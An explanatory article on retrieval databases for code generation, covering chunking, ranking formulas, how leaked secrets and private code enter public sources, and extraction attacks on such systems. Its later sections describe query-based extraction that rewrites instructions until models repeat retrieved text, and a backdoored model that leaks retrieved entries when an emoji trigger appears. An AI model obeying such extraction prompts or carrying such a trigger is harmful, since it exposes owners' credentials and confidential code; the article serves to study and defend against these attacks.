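# Screening code retrieval databases for harmful and confidential content

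## How a code retrieval database is built and used

A code retrieval database is a searchable store of code and documentation that supplies examples to a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that can write new text, including software. When a programmer asks for code, a search component searches the store for related material, and the model receives the best matches along with the request. Researchers call this retrieval-augmented code generation. The store can hold a company's own code, public code or both. *CodePoisonRAG* (Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko, 2026) notes that builders often fill the store from public datasets and public repositories (online folders where developers keep and share their projects), assuming these sources are harmless.

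People use retrieval because a model's own knowledge stops growing when its training ends, while a repository may change several times a day. In *CodeRAG-Bench*, a 2024 test by Wang, Asai and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 2.3% of a set of real repository problems without help and 30.7% when the researchers gave it the files that needed editing. A working system would probably solve fewer, because it has to find those files itself.

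Suppose a programmer who runs a web server types this request: write a function that lets a user download a log file. (A log file is the running record that a program keeps of its own activity.)

### Collecting and splitting the code

Most of the work happens before a user makes a request. Wang and colleagues assembled about 25 million documents from public sources: 23.5 million posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, 1.7 million files from the code-hosting site GitHub, 79,400 tutorial pages, 34,000 pages of documentation for Python libraries and 1,100 solved programming exercises. They took the posts and the GitHub files from RedPajama, a published dataset, and the tutorials from a general crawl of the web. A builder who reuses existing collections takes in whatever the earlier compilers left in, including code that its authors have since corrected or withdrawn.

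Published research datasets are another starting point. The database in *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contains 12,053 functions in C, C++, Java and Python, taken from ReposVul, a collection of real security flaws with a repaired version of each. Companies also run such databases as a service. Exa, a search company, indexes code examples from GitHub and from its own web index. Context7 supplies software documentation to coding assistants, and anyone can submit a repository or website to it (Shannon, *Quality and Safety in Context7*).

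The builder then splits each file into entries, the units that the system stores and retrieves. Practitioners call this chunking. One method makes each function an entry. Another, the sliding window, cuts the file into overlapping blocks of fixed size, regardless of the code's structure. A third, cAST, parses the code and merges neighbouring pieces of syntax up to a size limit.

How code is split into entries affects completion quality. *How Does Chunking Affect Retrieval-Augmented Code Completion?* (Wu, Jahangirova and colleagues, 2026) compared four methods across 864 combinations of retriever, model and settings. On one benchmark, which requires calls to code elsewhere in the repository, models completed 34.1% of cases exactly with no retrieval, 42.3% with one function per entry and about 46% with each of the other methods, including a plain sliding window that does not parse the code.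 An earlier study by the developers of cAST found a gain from parsing, which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports as 4.3 percentage points in the share of relevant material among the first five results. The study by Wu and colleagues is the broader test because it varied the retriever and the model, while the earlier study used one of each, but it covers only Python.

Splitting also determines how much context a screening tool has. A sliding window can put a password at the top of a file and the function that uses it in different entries, or separate a safety check from the line it protects. A tool that inspects entries one at a time would then miss the connection.

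*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends storing each entry with the revision of the source it came from. The revision is part of the entry's provenance, the record of its repository, version, author, date and licence. A builder who discards provenance at this stage will find it hard to reconstruct.

### Ranking the entries

The retriever is the component that ranks entries for a request. Keyword retrievers compare words. Dense retrievers compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text or piece of code so that similar items lie close together. A separate embedding model computes one list for each entry in advance, and the builder stores these in an index. When the request arrives, the same model turns it into a list too, and the retriever looks for the nearest entries. The usual measure of nearness is cosine similarity:

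$$\cos(q,e)=\frac{q\cdot e}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert e\rVert}=\frac{\sum_i q_i e_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i e_i^2}}$$

Here *q* is the embedding of the request and *e* is the embedding of an entry. The result is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Because the formula divides by their lengths, only their directions affect the result.

Keyword retrievers mostly use a formula called BM25, which Sunil, V and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation*, give in this form:

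$$\text{score}(q,d)=\sum_{t}\text{IDF}(t)\cdot\frac{f(t,d)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t,d)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{\text{avgdl}}\right)}$$

The sum runs over the words *t* that the request and the entry *d* share. IDF gives rarer words more weight, *f* is the number of times the word occurs in the entry, and |*d*|/avgdl is the entry's length divided by the average length. The constants *k*₁ and *b* control how much repetition and length affect the score. If each shared word occurs once and the entry is of average length, the large fraction equals 1 and the score is the sum of the word weights.

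A toy database of three equally long entries illustrates both methods. Each embedding has two numbers. The first measures how much the text concerns logs, and the second how much it concerns sending a file to someone. Real embeddings are far longer, from 768 to 4,096 numbers in the tests by Wang and colleagues, and no single number has a readable meaning. The request's embedding is (3, 4), which has length 5. Each word's weight is the natural logarithm of the number of entries divided by the number that contain the word. This gives 1.1 for "download", which occurs in one entry, and 0.4 each for "log" and "file", which occur in two.

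| Entry | Embedding | Cosine similarity | Keyword score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download log file | (4, 3) | 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96 | 1.1 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.9 |
| Stream attachment to browser | (0, 2) | 8 / (5 × 2) = 0.80 | 0 |
| Compress old log file | (1, 0) | 3 / (5 × 1) = 0.60 | 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 |

Both retrievers rank the log download first. In second place, the dense retriever returns the attachment function, which does a similar job but uses different words, while the keyword retriever returns the compression function, which shares words but does something else.

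Wang and colleagues found the same trade-off at a larger scale. They scored retrievers from 0 to 100 on how near the top they placed the right documents. When the task was to find code within the same repository, BM25 scored 93.2 and beat seven of the nine dense retrievers, probably because code in one project reuses the same names. When the task was to find documentation for data-science libraries, BM25 scored 5.2 and the best dense retriever scored 33.1. Some systems add a re-ranker, a slower model that processes the request together with each leading candidate and reorders the list.

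Both formulas measure only how closely code resembles the query, so a log-download function with a dangerous flaw ranks as high as a safe one that uses the same words and does the same job.

### From the prompt to the finished function

The system pastes the top results into the prompt, the text that the model receives, next to the programmer's request. Wang and colleagues used the top five results, while Wu and colleagues used ten and capped their total length. Raising that cap from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens (word fragments) improved completion by up to 4.2 percentage points. The model then writes a function using both the request and the examples.

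Lin and colleagues illustrate the danger with `gets`, an old C function that reads input without checking its length. If a retrieved example calls `gets`, the new code may call it too. They found in experiments that flawed examples make flawed output more common.

### Agents that search live

Many coding agents, which are language models that can run commands and work in several steps, don't use a prebuilt index of the project they are working on. They usually search it with grep, a command that finds every line containing a given string, as *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (2026) describes. The agent searches for a string such as "log" or "download", reads the matches, revises its guess and searches again. Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini Code Assist mostly work this way.

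The company behind the code editor Cursor has tried both designs. Its researchers Heule, Jia and Jain reported that adding embedding search made its agent 12.5% more accurate on average at answering questions about a codebase. Cursor has since dropped embedding search. Staff wrote in Alphayellowcat's forum thread, *What do you think about Cursor removing the codebase indexing settings?*, that newer models had become so good with grep that embedding search no longer helped meaningfully, and that Cursor no longer computes embeddings of users' code or stores them on its servers.

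Published comparisons have reached different results. Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering*, compared a prebuilt index with a live search in which a helper agent explores the repository and returns a condensed result. The index answered 65.2% of questions correctly, against 46.2% for the live search, and each correct answer cost less than half as much. Sen, Kasturi and Lumer (2026), in *Is Grep All You Need?*, found that grep generally did better. However, they tested it on 116 questions about past conversations, not code, and the scores depended heavily on the software around the model. These results do not settle which design is better for code, and the answer may well change as models get better at guessing search words.

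Live search has no indexing step, which removes one chance to screen the material. The agent can find any file in the project folder, including forgotten password files, unless someone has excluded it. Cursor's grep, for example, skips files listed in `.gitignore` and `.cursorignore`.

For public code, such agents often still depend on a prebuilt index that another company maintains. According to OpenAI's *Config basics*, the company's coding agent Codex searches a stored copy of web results by default. OpenAI does this to reduce exposure to prompt injection, text that someone plants to give the model instructions, but still tells users to treat the results as untrusted. Codex switches to live pages by default when a user grants it full access to the computer. Exa and Context7 provide similar prebuilt indexes of code examples and documentation.

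### Retrieved code and training data

Public code is also used to train models. Training adjusts the model's weights, the very large set of numbers that determines its output, and afterwards the model no longer needs the code. What it learned is spread across the weights, so it is hard to look up or remove a particular file.

An entry is stored outside the model as ordinary text, and the model receives it word for word when it ranks high enough. A password that occurred once in the training data may leave no recoverable trace, but the same password in an entry reaches the model intact every time the retriever selects that entry. Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues point out that models use facts in the prompt more reliably than facts from training. This makes retrieval useful, but it also makes a bad entry more likely to affect the output.

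The builder can delete an entry and its embedding, and the next search will not find it. If a file changes, only its entries need new embeddings, and the model needs no retraining. But deletion affects only that database. The model may have been trained on the same file, and code it already generated from the entry remains wherever programmers put it.

### Three kinds of unwanted material

First, the log-file request might return confidential material. An old download script may contain the server's password because its author typed it into the code. Such a password is a secret, a credential that gives access to something. API keys, tokens and private keys are also secrets, and developers accidentally publish very large numbers of them. *SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher et al., 2026), a review of privacy in retrieval systems, separates private information, such as a person's medical history, from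 confidential information, such as internal company plans that the parties have agreed to keep secret. It treats both as a single data protection problem, which suits code databases because one file can contain both.

Some entries contain accidental flaws that an attacker could exploit. Two public catalogues help to name such flaws. Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists types of weakness, and Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) lists individual known vulnerabilities in particular products.

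The type most relevant to the log-file request is path traversal, number 22 in the first catalogue (MITRE, *CWE-22*). It occurs when a program builds a file path from a user-supplied name without neutralising special elements such as "../", which means "go up one folder". If logs are stored in `/var/log/app` and a visitor asks for `../../../etc/passwd`, a function that doesn't neutralise the "../" elements returns the system's list of user accounts.

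CVE-2026-25069, for example, is a flaw in the log file functions of SunFounder's Pironman Dashboard, version 1.3.13 and earlier, that lets a remote attacker read and delete arbitrary files without logging in (US National Vulnerability Database, *CVE-2026-25069 Detail*). INCIBE, the Spanish cybersecurity institute, classes it as CWE-22 (path traversal) and rates its severity 9.3 out of 10 (*CVE-2026-25069*, 2026). A path traversal flaw found in August 2026 in the "Log File Download Endpoint" of an unrelated product, wvp-GB28181-pro, received its own number (CERT.hr, *CVE-2026-19829*, 2026).

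The dashboard's code is on GitHub. A database that copied an affected version would contain flawed code that closely matches the programmer's request. A builder who had recorded the repository and version could find that entry by looking up the CVE. Many flawed functions have never been reported and so have no CVE, and finding them requires analysing the code itself.

The third kind is the poisoned entry, which an attacker places in a source so that the retriever will select it and it will influence the output. It may contain a deliberate vulnerability, or malicious code that does harm when someone runs it. Gadey and colleagues assume an attacker with no access to the victim's system, who publishes the entry in a public repository or dataset and waits for a database builder to collect it.

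A planted flaw can look exactly like an accidental one, but an attacker can match it to the request. Gadey and colleagues observe that a path traversal example from a function for unpacking archives may have little effect on a request for a log download, because the retriever may rank the example low or the model may not copy its pattern. An attacker can instead write a log download function that contains the flaw.

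### Four points at which to stop it

During collection, the builder decides which repositories, sites and versions to copy. Rejecting a source at this stage takes little effort and keeps out everything in it, but the builder judges sources more by reputation and version number than by their code.

Indexing is the first point at which a tool can inspect every entry. The tool can drop the log script that contains a password, or redact the script by replacing the password with a placeholder. At this stage, Context7 runs a classifier over each piece of public documentation to detect prompt injection and signs of malware, and does not index what the classifier flags. A scan at indexing can catch only what its rules cover that day, so finding a vulnerability reported a month later requires another scan.

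During retrieval, the system can withhold entries the user isn't authorized to see, or rank doubtful ones lower. Shannon describes a trust score that Context7 uses in ranking, based on signals such as the repository owner's stars, followers and account age. A patient attacker could build up several of these signals.

Some material cannot be removed before the search. Bodea and colleagues give the example of personal information that the retriever needs to find the right entry. This information can only be protected after the search.

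A check on the output examines the finished function before anyone runs it. Of these checks, only this one can catch a flaw that the model introduced itself, and models do write vulnerable code even with no examples in the prompt. It comes too late to keep secrets such as passwords from the model, and if another company runs the model, those secrets have already left the organization.

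## How secrets and private code reach public sources

Most secrets get into public code because a programmer typed one into a file and then published the file. A program that connects to a server needs the server's password, and the quickest way to supply it is to write it into the code. It is safer to keep the password outside the code and have the program read it at start-up. Many projects put such values in a file named `.env` and tell Git to ignore that file. (Git is the version control system most programmers use to record and share their work, and each recorded change is called a commit.) If someone forgets to tell Git to ignore the file, the next upload publishes every password in it.

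*Pushed by Accident* (Krause, Klemmer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 109 developers, of whom 33 (30.3%) had experienced a leak. The sample may over-represent such developers, since only 59 of the 5,310 GitHub users invited gave usable answers. The other 50 respondents were paid freelancers. The researchers also interviewed 14 developers who had leaked secrets, all through values written into code or configuration files. Eight of them had used no safeguard beforehand.

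Leaving `.env` files out of a database doesn't keep out every secret, because ordinary code and documentation can contain them too. In *How I Scanned all of GitHub’s “Oops Commits” for Leaked Secrets*, the security researcher Sharon Brizinov ranked file names by how often they contained working secrets. `.env` came first, but the list also includes `index.js`, `app.py` and `README.md`.

Some official documentation teaches developers to write keys directly into files. Setup guides for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to outside tools, often show the reader's key in a configuration file. GitGuardian, a company that sells secret detection, counted 24,008 different secrets in such files on public GitHub in 2025 and confirmed that 2,117 of them worked (*The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, 2026).

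In late 2025, an attack called Shai-Hulud 2 spread through npm, the public registry of JavaScript packages. Attackers planted code in packages to collect secrets from the machines of developers who installed them. GitGuardian rescanned the data stolen from 6,943 machines and found 33,185 different secrets, at least 3,760 of which still worked. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, including shell profiles, build outputs and editor settings, and someone could publish any of these copies by mistake.

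The text of GitGuardian's report gives the share of machines with more than ten secrets as about 30%, but GitGuardian's chart shows 3,074 of the 6,943 machines, or 44%. Servers that build and test software automatically made up 59% of the machines; the rest were personal computers. The sample covers only machines that installed an infected package, so it is weak evidence about developers who don't use JavaScript.

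### Deleted secrets in version history

Suppose the author of the log-download script notices the server's password in it, replaces the password with a reference to `.env` and commits the change. The current file no longer contains the password, but Git keeps the old version, and `git log -p` prints it.

Truffle Security's *Leaked and Still Live* found that 80.9% of the leaked secrets it tracked still worked six months after they were reported. The company, which makes the secret scanner TruffleHog, had scanned GitLab and Bitbucket, two rivals of GitHub, in autumn 2025 and reported more than 22,000 valid secrets to users and service providers. In 33% of the repositories with valid secrets, the developer had overwritten the file but left the secret in the history, and 63.7% of developers had done nothing. Revoking a secret, which means cancelling it with the service that issued it, ends the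 danger.

A more careful author might rewrite the history by moving the project back to the commit before the mistake and forcing GitHub to accept the shortened version. New copies of the repository no longer contain the bad commit, but GitHub keeps it and shows it to anyone who has its identifier. The first four characters of the identifier can be enough, which leaves only 65,536 combinations to try.

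A public project called GH Archive records every public event on GitHub. A forced deletion appears there as an upload with no commits, together with the identifier of the commit that the author tried to remove. Brizinov collected these events back to 2020, fetched the "deleted" commits and found thousands of working secrets. One gave administrator access to every repository of Istio, a widely used networking project, and Istio revoked it promptly. Leon estimates in *How to Scan Force Pushed Commits for Secrets* that tens of millions of such commits are publicly accessible.

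A code database that indexes full histories includes passwords that were later overwritten, while one that copies only the current files leaves them out if the copy is made after the fix. Datasets that pair flawed code with its repaired version, like the ReposVul collection described earlier, need old versions of files.

### Private work in personal accounts

A developer interviewed by Krause and colleagues described a coworker who worked "off the books" in a repository outside the company's GitHub organisation, possibly under a personal account. Companies' scanning tools and rules usually don't cover such repositories.

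In May 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) learned that a contractor had copied one of its build and deployment repositories to a personal GitHub account to set up cloud infrastructure, and had added administrator credentials (HSToday's *Lessons from CISA's Recent Cyber Incident*). The copy, named "Private-CISA", was public from 13 November 2025 to 15 May 2026. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that the contractor had switched off GitHub's default block on uploads that contain recognisable secrets.

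GitGuardian's *How we got a CISA GitHub leak taken down in 26 hours* (2026) describes a leaked repository containing 844 MB of plaintext passwords, private keys, infrastructure code, build logs and backups of internal documents. Of this, 498 MB was in the current files and the rest was in the Git history. GitGuardian's automatic system had already sent the contractor nine warnings. The cloud keys kept working for about 48 hours after the repository was taken down. CISA says its logs show that nobody used the leaked credentials outside its own systems and that no mission data was exposed (KrebsOnSecurity).

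Much of that material contained no passwords. Internal manuals and infrastructure code are confidential because of who owns them, so a scanner that looks for strings resembling keys would miss them.

### Leaked and stolen company code

On 31 March 2026 the security researcher Chaofan Shou noticed that Anthropic had shipped its coding agent, Claude Code, with a 59.8 MB file from which anyone could recover the program's source code. *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that the file contained 512,000 lines. Anthropic blamed a packaging error and said the release exposed no credentials or customer data (*'More Open Than OpenAI'*, IBTimes UK, 2026).

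Heise's *Claude Code Leak* reports that copies spread across GitHub within hours, before Anthropic deleted the original. GitHub first processed a copyright takedown against a network of about 8,100 repositories. Anthropic then withdrew most of it, leaving one repository and 96 forks, which are copies that GitHub links to their original (APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*). These links make forks easy to find, but a copy that someone downloads and uploads again under a new name has no such link. A database builder who collects that copy will record the uploader's name and chosen licence as its provenance.

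Stolen code can also enter a code database once someone reposts it. In October 2025, according to GitGuardian, a criminal group took 570 GB from 28,000 internal repositories of Red Hat's consulting business, including customers' credentials and network details.

Companies also expose secrets on servers they run themselves. GitGuardian found thousands of privately run GitLab servers and Docker registries (stores of packaged software) that anyone on the internet could read without a password. They contained 80,000 secrets, about 10,000 of them valid.

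### Repositories that were public only briefly

*Wayback Copilot* (2025), by the security company Lasso, describes a leak from one of Lasso's own private repositories. Someone had briefly made the repository public by mistake, and Microsoft's search engine Bing indexed its pages during that time. GitHub later correctly refused access to the repository, but Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot still returned its contents on request. ChatGPT, which also used Bing, revealed only that the repository existed.

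To measure the problem, Lasso then used GH Archive to list organisations' repositories that had been public at some point in 2024, picked out those that GitHub no longer showed, and searched Bing for stored copies. It recovered data from 20,580 repositories belonging to 16,290 organisations and found more than 300 secrets in them, along with the names of over 100 internal software packages. Many owners probably published their code on purpose and later withdrew it, so the repository count probably overstates the number of accidental exposures.

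Microsoft rated the issue as low severity. Within two weeks it removed the links to cached pages, but this blocked only human visitors. In January 2025 Lasso still got Copilot to reproduce code from a repository that GitHub had removed after Microsoft took legal action against the group behind it. Copilot was retrieving from Bing's stored pages, so it could still return code that had been deleted from GitHub.

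### How many secrets are public

The largest counts come from the annual report by GitGuardian, which found 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits made in 2025, up 34% from 2024. The company found at least one secret in 5.6% of the public repositories it monitored. The share was 32.2% among internal company repositories, which matters to firms that plan to index their own code.

GitGuardian also reports that 1.5% of the year's 1.94 billion public commits contained a secret. This figure is probably the number of secrets per hundred commits, because 28.65 million secrets divided by 1.94 billion commits rounds to 1.5%. One commit can contain several secrets, so the share of commits with a secret may be somewhat lower.

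In 2025, commits that listed Claude Code as a co-author leaked secrets about twice as often as the average commit. Their rate peaked at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits in August and had fallen to 13 by December, about the same as the rate for human programmers.

Of the 28.65 million secrets GitGuardian counted, 55.4% matched the known format of a particular service's keys. The rest are generic secrets, such as passwords, which GitGuardian identifies from context with the help of machine learning. It discards likely false alarms and leaves out repositories with abnormal leak rates. It doesn't confirm that every counted secret works, and for many kinds no such test exists.

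The number of secrets detected depends a good deal on the filter. GitGuardian originally reported 23.8 million secrets for 2024, but the figure fell to about 21 million after it improved its filter and reprocessed the old data. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) rightly calls the earlier count "a vendor measurement, not a census". GitGuardian also sells secret detection, so it benefits when the problem looks large.

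Academic counts are smaller than GitGuardian's. In 2019, Meli and colleagues found more than 100,000 public repositories with leaked secrets and thousands of new secrets a day, according to Krause and colleagues. GitGuardian's total comes to about 78,000 a day. Part of the gap is due to growth, since the yearly number of public commits nearly quadrupled between 2019 and 2025. Much of the rest is probably because academic scans have mostly looked for keys with a recognisable format. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) reports that Feng and colleagues used neural networks to look for passwords and detected 142,479 in 64,045 GitHub repositories. The academic work supports GitGuardian's finding that leaks are very common, but it can't confirm a figure as exact as 28.65 million.

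Web pages also expose secrets. *Research finds 12,000 'Live' API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (Leon, 2025) describes Truffle Security's scan of the 2.67 billion pages in the December 2024 archive of Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages that many AI developers use for training. The scanner tried each suspected secret with the service that had issued it and counted only those that worked, a stricter measure than GitGuardian's.

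It found 11,908 valid secrets on 2.76 million pages, or about one page in a thousand. Most of the secrets (63%) appeared on more than one page, and one key appeared 57,029 times. A builder who adds tutorials from a web crawl, as Wang and colleagues did for the retrieval test described earlier, uses the same kind of material.

*Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) found 1,748 secrets in a crawl of 10 million pages, a far higher density than in Common Crawl, and 84% of them were in JavaScript files. Common Crawl mostly stores pages without the separate script files they load, which may account for much of the difference.

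### Why a snapshot keeps what the owner deleted

Leaked secrets often keep working for years. GitGuardian retests the secrets it has confirmed as valid. Of those from 2022, nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and over 64% in January 2026, when 77% of those from 2025 also still worked. Almost a quarter of the 2025 secrets had therefore stopped working within about a year, while the 2022 group lost only about six percentage points in its fourth year. This suggests that owners who revoke a secret usually do so early and that most others never do. Toyota, for example, took more than five years to cancel a credential published on GitHub in 2017 that exposed the accounts of 296,019 customers, according to Krause and colleagues.

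A database built from a snapshot contains what was public on the day of the copy. Suppose the log-download script goes online with its password on 1 March, a builder copies the repository on 10 March, and the author deletes it on 12 March. GitHub has no record of who made copies and does not notify them. In September the retriever can still return the script with its password, and the password still works if the author relied on deletion and never revoked it.

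Published datasets make it harder to keep deleted files out of a database, because updating from a dataset that is years old brings the same files back. Builders who copy directly from live repositories can check whether each file still exists.

By the time a database is ready, attackers probably already have any secret that was on GitHub. When Truffle Security published decoy cloud keys as a test, the GitHub key was used 43 times within an hour and the GitLab key twice, while the Bitbucket key was not used in 48 hours. Secrets from GitLab and Bitbucket may well reach a database before an attacker finds them. A database also brings secrets to people who weren't looking for any, such as a programmer who only wanted a log-download function.

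Revoking a secret makes every copy harmless at once, including copies the owner doesn't know about. After the Common Crawl scan, Truffle Security worked with the most affected service providers to cancel or replace several thousand keys, without anyone having to change the archive. Private source code and internal documents can't be revoked, so once someone has copied them, the owner can only ask each holder to delete them.

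## How confidential material gets out of a retrieval database

A password in a retrieval database can get out in three ways. A programmer makes an ordinary request, and the retriever returns the entry containing the password. An attacker sends many queries to copy the database piece by piece. A thief steals the stored embeddings and reconstructs the text from them.

### What counts as a leak

Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Security and Privacy*, give a formal definition of verbatim leakage. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation.) Let *D* be the database, *S* the sensitive part of *D*, and *y* the system's answer. Verbatim leakage occurs if

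$$\exists\, s\in S \quad\text{such that}\quad s\subseteq y$$

An answer is a leak if it contains at least one sensitive item from *S* word for word. If *S* includes the password from the log-download script, any answer containing that password is a leak, even if the model rewrote the rest of the script.

Experiments mostly use a looser test, because models change spacing and correct spelling as they copy. They compare the answer with a retrieved entry *d* and count the entry as extracted if the similarity reaches a threshold τ:

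$$\text{sim}(y,d)\ge\tau$$

The two tests can give different results for secrets. Suppose the log-download script is 1,000 characters long, including a 20-character password. If a model copies the whole script but replaces the password, it reproduces 98% of the text, so the looser test counts an extraction even though the password did not leak. If a model writes a new function and keeps only the password, the looser test does not count an extraction even though the password leaked. Published extraction rates therefore measure how much text gets out, but they are a poor measure of how many secrets do.

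The strict definition also misses some leaks. If an answer contains the password with a space after every second letter, the exact string is absent, but anyone can restore it.

Arzanipour and colleagues also classify attackers by their access to the system and their knowledge of its data. Extraction attackers can typically only send queries and read answers. Some know nothing about the database's contents, while others know part of them. If the database was built from public repositories, attackers probably know more about its contents, since they can browse the likely sources.

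### Ordinary requests

If the log-download request retrieves the script containing the password, the model may copy the line that connects to the server, including the password. If the programmer then commits the new function to a public repository, the password is published again, this time under the programmer's name. Bodea and colleagues point out that systems also store prompts and answers in logs, conversation histories and caches, where other users may later find them.

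*RAGLeak* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence of how often models copy retrieved code. It tested three small models on CodeSearchNet, a public collection of functions and their descriptions, with three retrieved entries per request. An answer counted as an extraction if it scored above 0.5 against the retrieved text on ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Unmodified models scored above 0.5 in 40–44% of the code cases, compared with at most 1% for medical conversations and company emails.

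The gap isn't surprising, because a coding assistant is supposed to copy good examples. However, the 40–44% figure probably overstates copying in everyday use. The models' answers came very close to the reference solutions, which suggests that the database often contained the requested function. Two programs that do the same job also share many words even without copying. The researchers did not count how many of the copied passages contained secrets.

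At this threshold, a filter that tries to stop leaks by blocking answers that resemble the retrieved text would also reject about two in five normal answers.

### Extraction by repeated queries

An extraction query usually combines text that steers the retriever towards particular entries with an instruction that gets the model to repeat what it received.

In *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to extract data from custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users can equip with their own files. All 25 randomly chosen GPTs leaked file contents within two queries. The researchers then sent 100 queries to each of two GPTs, one holding a book and the other a collection of Wikipedia articles.

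*External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a more elaborate attack. A second language model rewrites the instruction until the target complies, which took fewer than 16 queries on average in a test against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The attack then sends random text until the database returns an entry. Its next queries are slightly altered versions of that entry, so the retriever returns similar ones. When these queries stop producing new entries, the attack goes back to random text.

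The researchers' main test database held 1,000 medical conversations, and each query retrieved ten, so a perfect attacker would need 100 queries to see everything. The researchers allowed about 300.

| Study | Target | Size | Queries | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, 2024 | Custom GPT with a book | 77,000 words | 100 | 41% |
| Qi and colleagues, 2024 | Custom GPT with Wikipedia articles | 1,569,000 words | 100 | 3% |
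| He and colleagues | System using Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,000 entries | about 300 | 34–37% |
| He and colleagues | Systems using Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o mini or DeepSeek-V3 | 1,000 entries | about 300 | 46–49% |

The claim that the attack extracts 35% of the data where other attacks extract nothing comes from the Claude figure. The other attacks extract nothing only when the system's instructions forbid disclosure. Without such an instruction, an older attack recovered 11.1% of the data from the Claude system. The instruction had little effect on the new attack, whose share fell from 36.5% to 34.0%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from early 2025, and newer models may be more or less resistant.

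The main obstacle was getting the model to repeat its input. In a separate test, GPT-4o mini refused every plain request to do so. With the rewritten instruction and random text, the attack recovered 32.5% of the entries. The neighbourhood search and its refinements raised this to 54.2%.

The recovered share depends heavily on the size of the database. The GPT with the Wikipedia articles gave up only 3% of its text, but that is about 47,000 words, more than the roughly 32,000 recovered from the book. He and colleagues model random searching with a formula that makes the effect of size clear. If a database has *N* entries and each of *Q* queries returns *k* of them at random, the expected number of different entries seen is

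$$U=N\left(1-e^{-kQ/N}\right)$$

With 1,000 entries and 300 queries that each return ten, the formula gives 950 entries, or 95%. The attacks in the table recovered between 34% and 49%, because real queries keep returning the same entries and the models don't repeat all of them accurately. With the 12,053 functions that Lin and colleagues used, the same 300 queries would reach 22% at best. For the 25 million documents of Wang and colleagues, the limit is about one document in 8,000.

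However, an attacker who wants secrets doesn't need to extract a large share of the database, because they can query for code that tends to contain secrets, such as deployment scripts and database connections.

These tests used books, encyclopedia articles and medical conversations, but Chen and colleagues' experiments provide a rough comparison for code. A direct instruction to repeat the retrieved text succeeded in 52–67% of cases on CodeSearchNet, compared with only 3–10% of medical cases. Without the instruction, 40–44% of code answers already counted as extractions, so the instruction added 12 to 23 percentage points.

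### How attacks and defences compare

Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, tested six attacks against four defences. (The lead authors of the 2024 and 2026 studies are different people.) The four main datasets contained medical conversations, the emails of the energy company Enron, Harry Potter text and Pokémon descriptions. The benchmark scores retrieval as follows:

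$$\text{EE}^{R}=\frac{\text{different target entries retrieved}}{\text{all entries retrieved, counting repeats}}$$

If 200 queries retrieve ten entries each and 1,200 of those 2,000 results are distinct, the score is 60%, whether the database holds 2,000 entries or 20 million. The score measures how rarely an attack retrieves the same entry again, not how much of the database it retrieves.

Without any defence, the attacks scored between 11.7% and 60.9%. The best one, DGEA, searches for queries whose embeddings lie far from those of everything it has already obtained. The attacker must know which embedding model the system uses, and DGEA's score dropped sharply when the researchers ran it with the wrong one. Attacks that write natural-sounding queries scored about 25% but worked almost equally well with any embedding model. Outsiders rarely know the embedding model, so these lower scores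 are probably more realistic for a commercial service.

The researchers also required each new query to differ from all previous ones. This improved all six attacks, and the highest score rose to 71.8%.

One defence uses a language model to reject suspicious queries before the search. It stopped most attacks but missed IKEA, which uses ordinary-looking questions and never requests a copy. In tests on Chinese and Vietnamese medical data, IKEA's answers shared less than 2% of their wording with the retrieved text, against 53–100% for two other attacks. IKEA is therefore probably a poor way to steal secrets such as keys, which are useless if a few characters change, but a better way to steal design plans, which a paraphrase can reveal.

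Another defence discards entries whose similarity to the query is too low. A cosine similarity threshold of 0.5 or more stopped nearly every attack almost completely, but also made the system miss relevant entries for honest users. Telling the model to summarise also reduced copying, but this suits a customer-service assistant better than a coding assistant, whose users often need the exact code. None of the four defences gave complete protection.

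How the builder splits the material also affects how easily it can be extracted. In the 2026 benchmark by Qi and colleagues, fixed-length blocks were harder to extract than whole documents. In the 2024 study by Qi and colleagues, a model repeated text more accurately when the blocks stopped at the end of a sentence. Neither study tested code, but by analogy, a database with one complete function per entry may be easier to copy than one built with a sliding window.

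### Tampered models

An attacker can also supply the model. In the RAGLeak attack, the attacker publishes a model that answers normally until a request contains a particular emoji. It then outputs the retrieved entries in a scrambled form that the attacker can reverse. The attacker only needs to be able to send requests to the finished system, and does not need access to the database or the retriever.

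On CodeSearchNet, Chen and colleagues recovered the retrieved code in 86–88% of cases. A filter that compares answers with the retrieved text stopped every attack that copied openly, but it did not reduce RAGLeak's success because the scrambled output looked nothing like the original. Retraining the tampered models on clean data did not remove the behaviour. The models performed about as well as the originals on ordinary coding requests, so a builder who tests only the quality of answers would probably not notice the tampering.

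This risk applies to operators who download models or model adapters from strangers. The main experiments used models with about 3 billion weights, far smaller than the best coding models, though the attack also worked on one with 7 billion.

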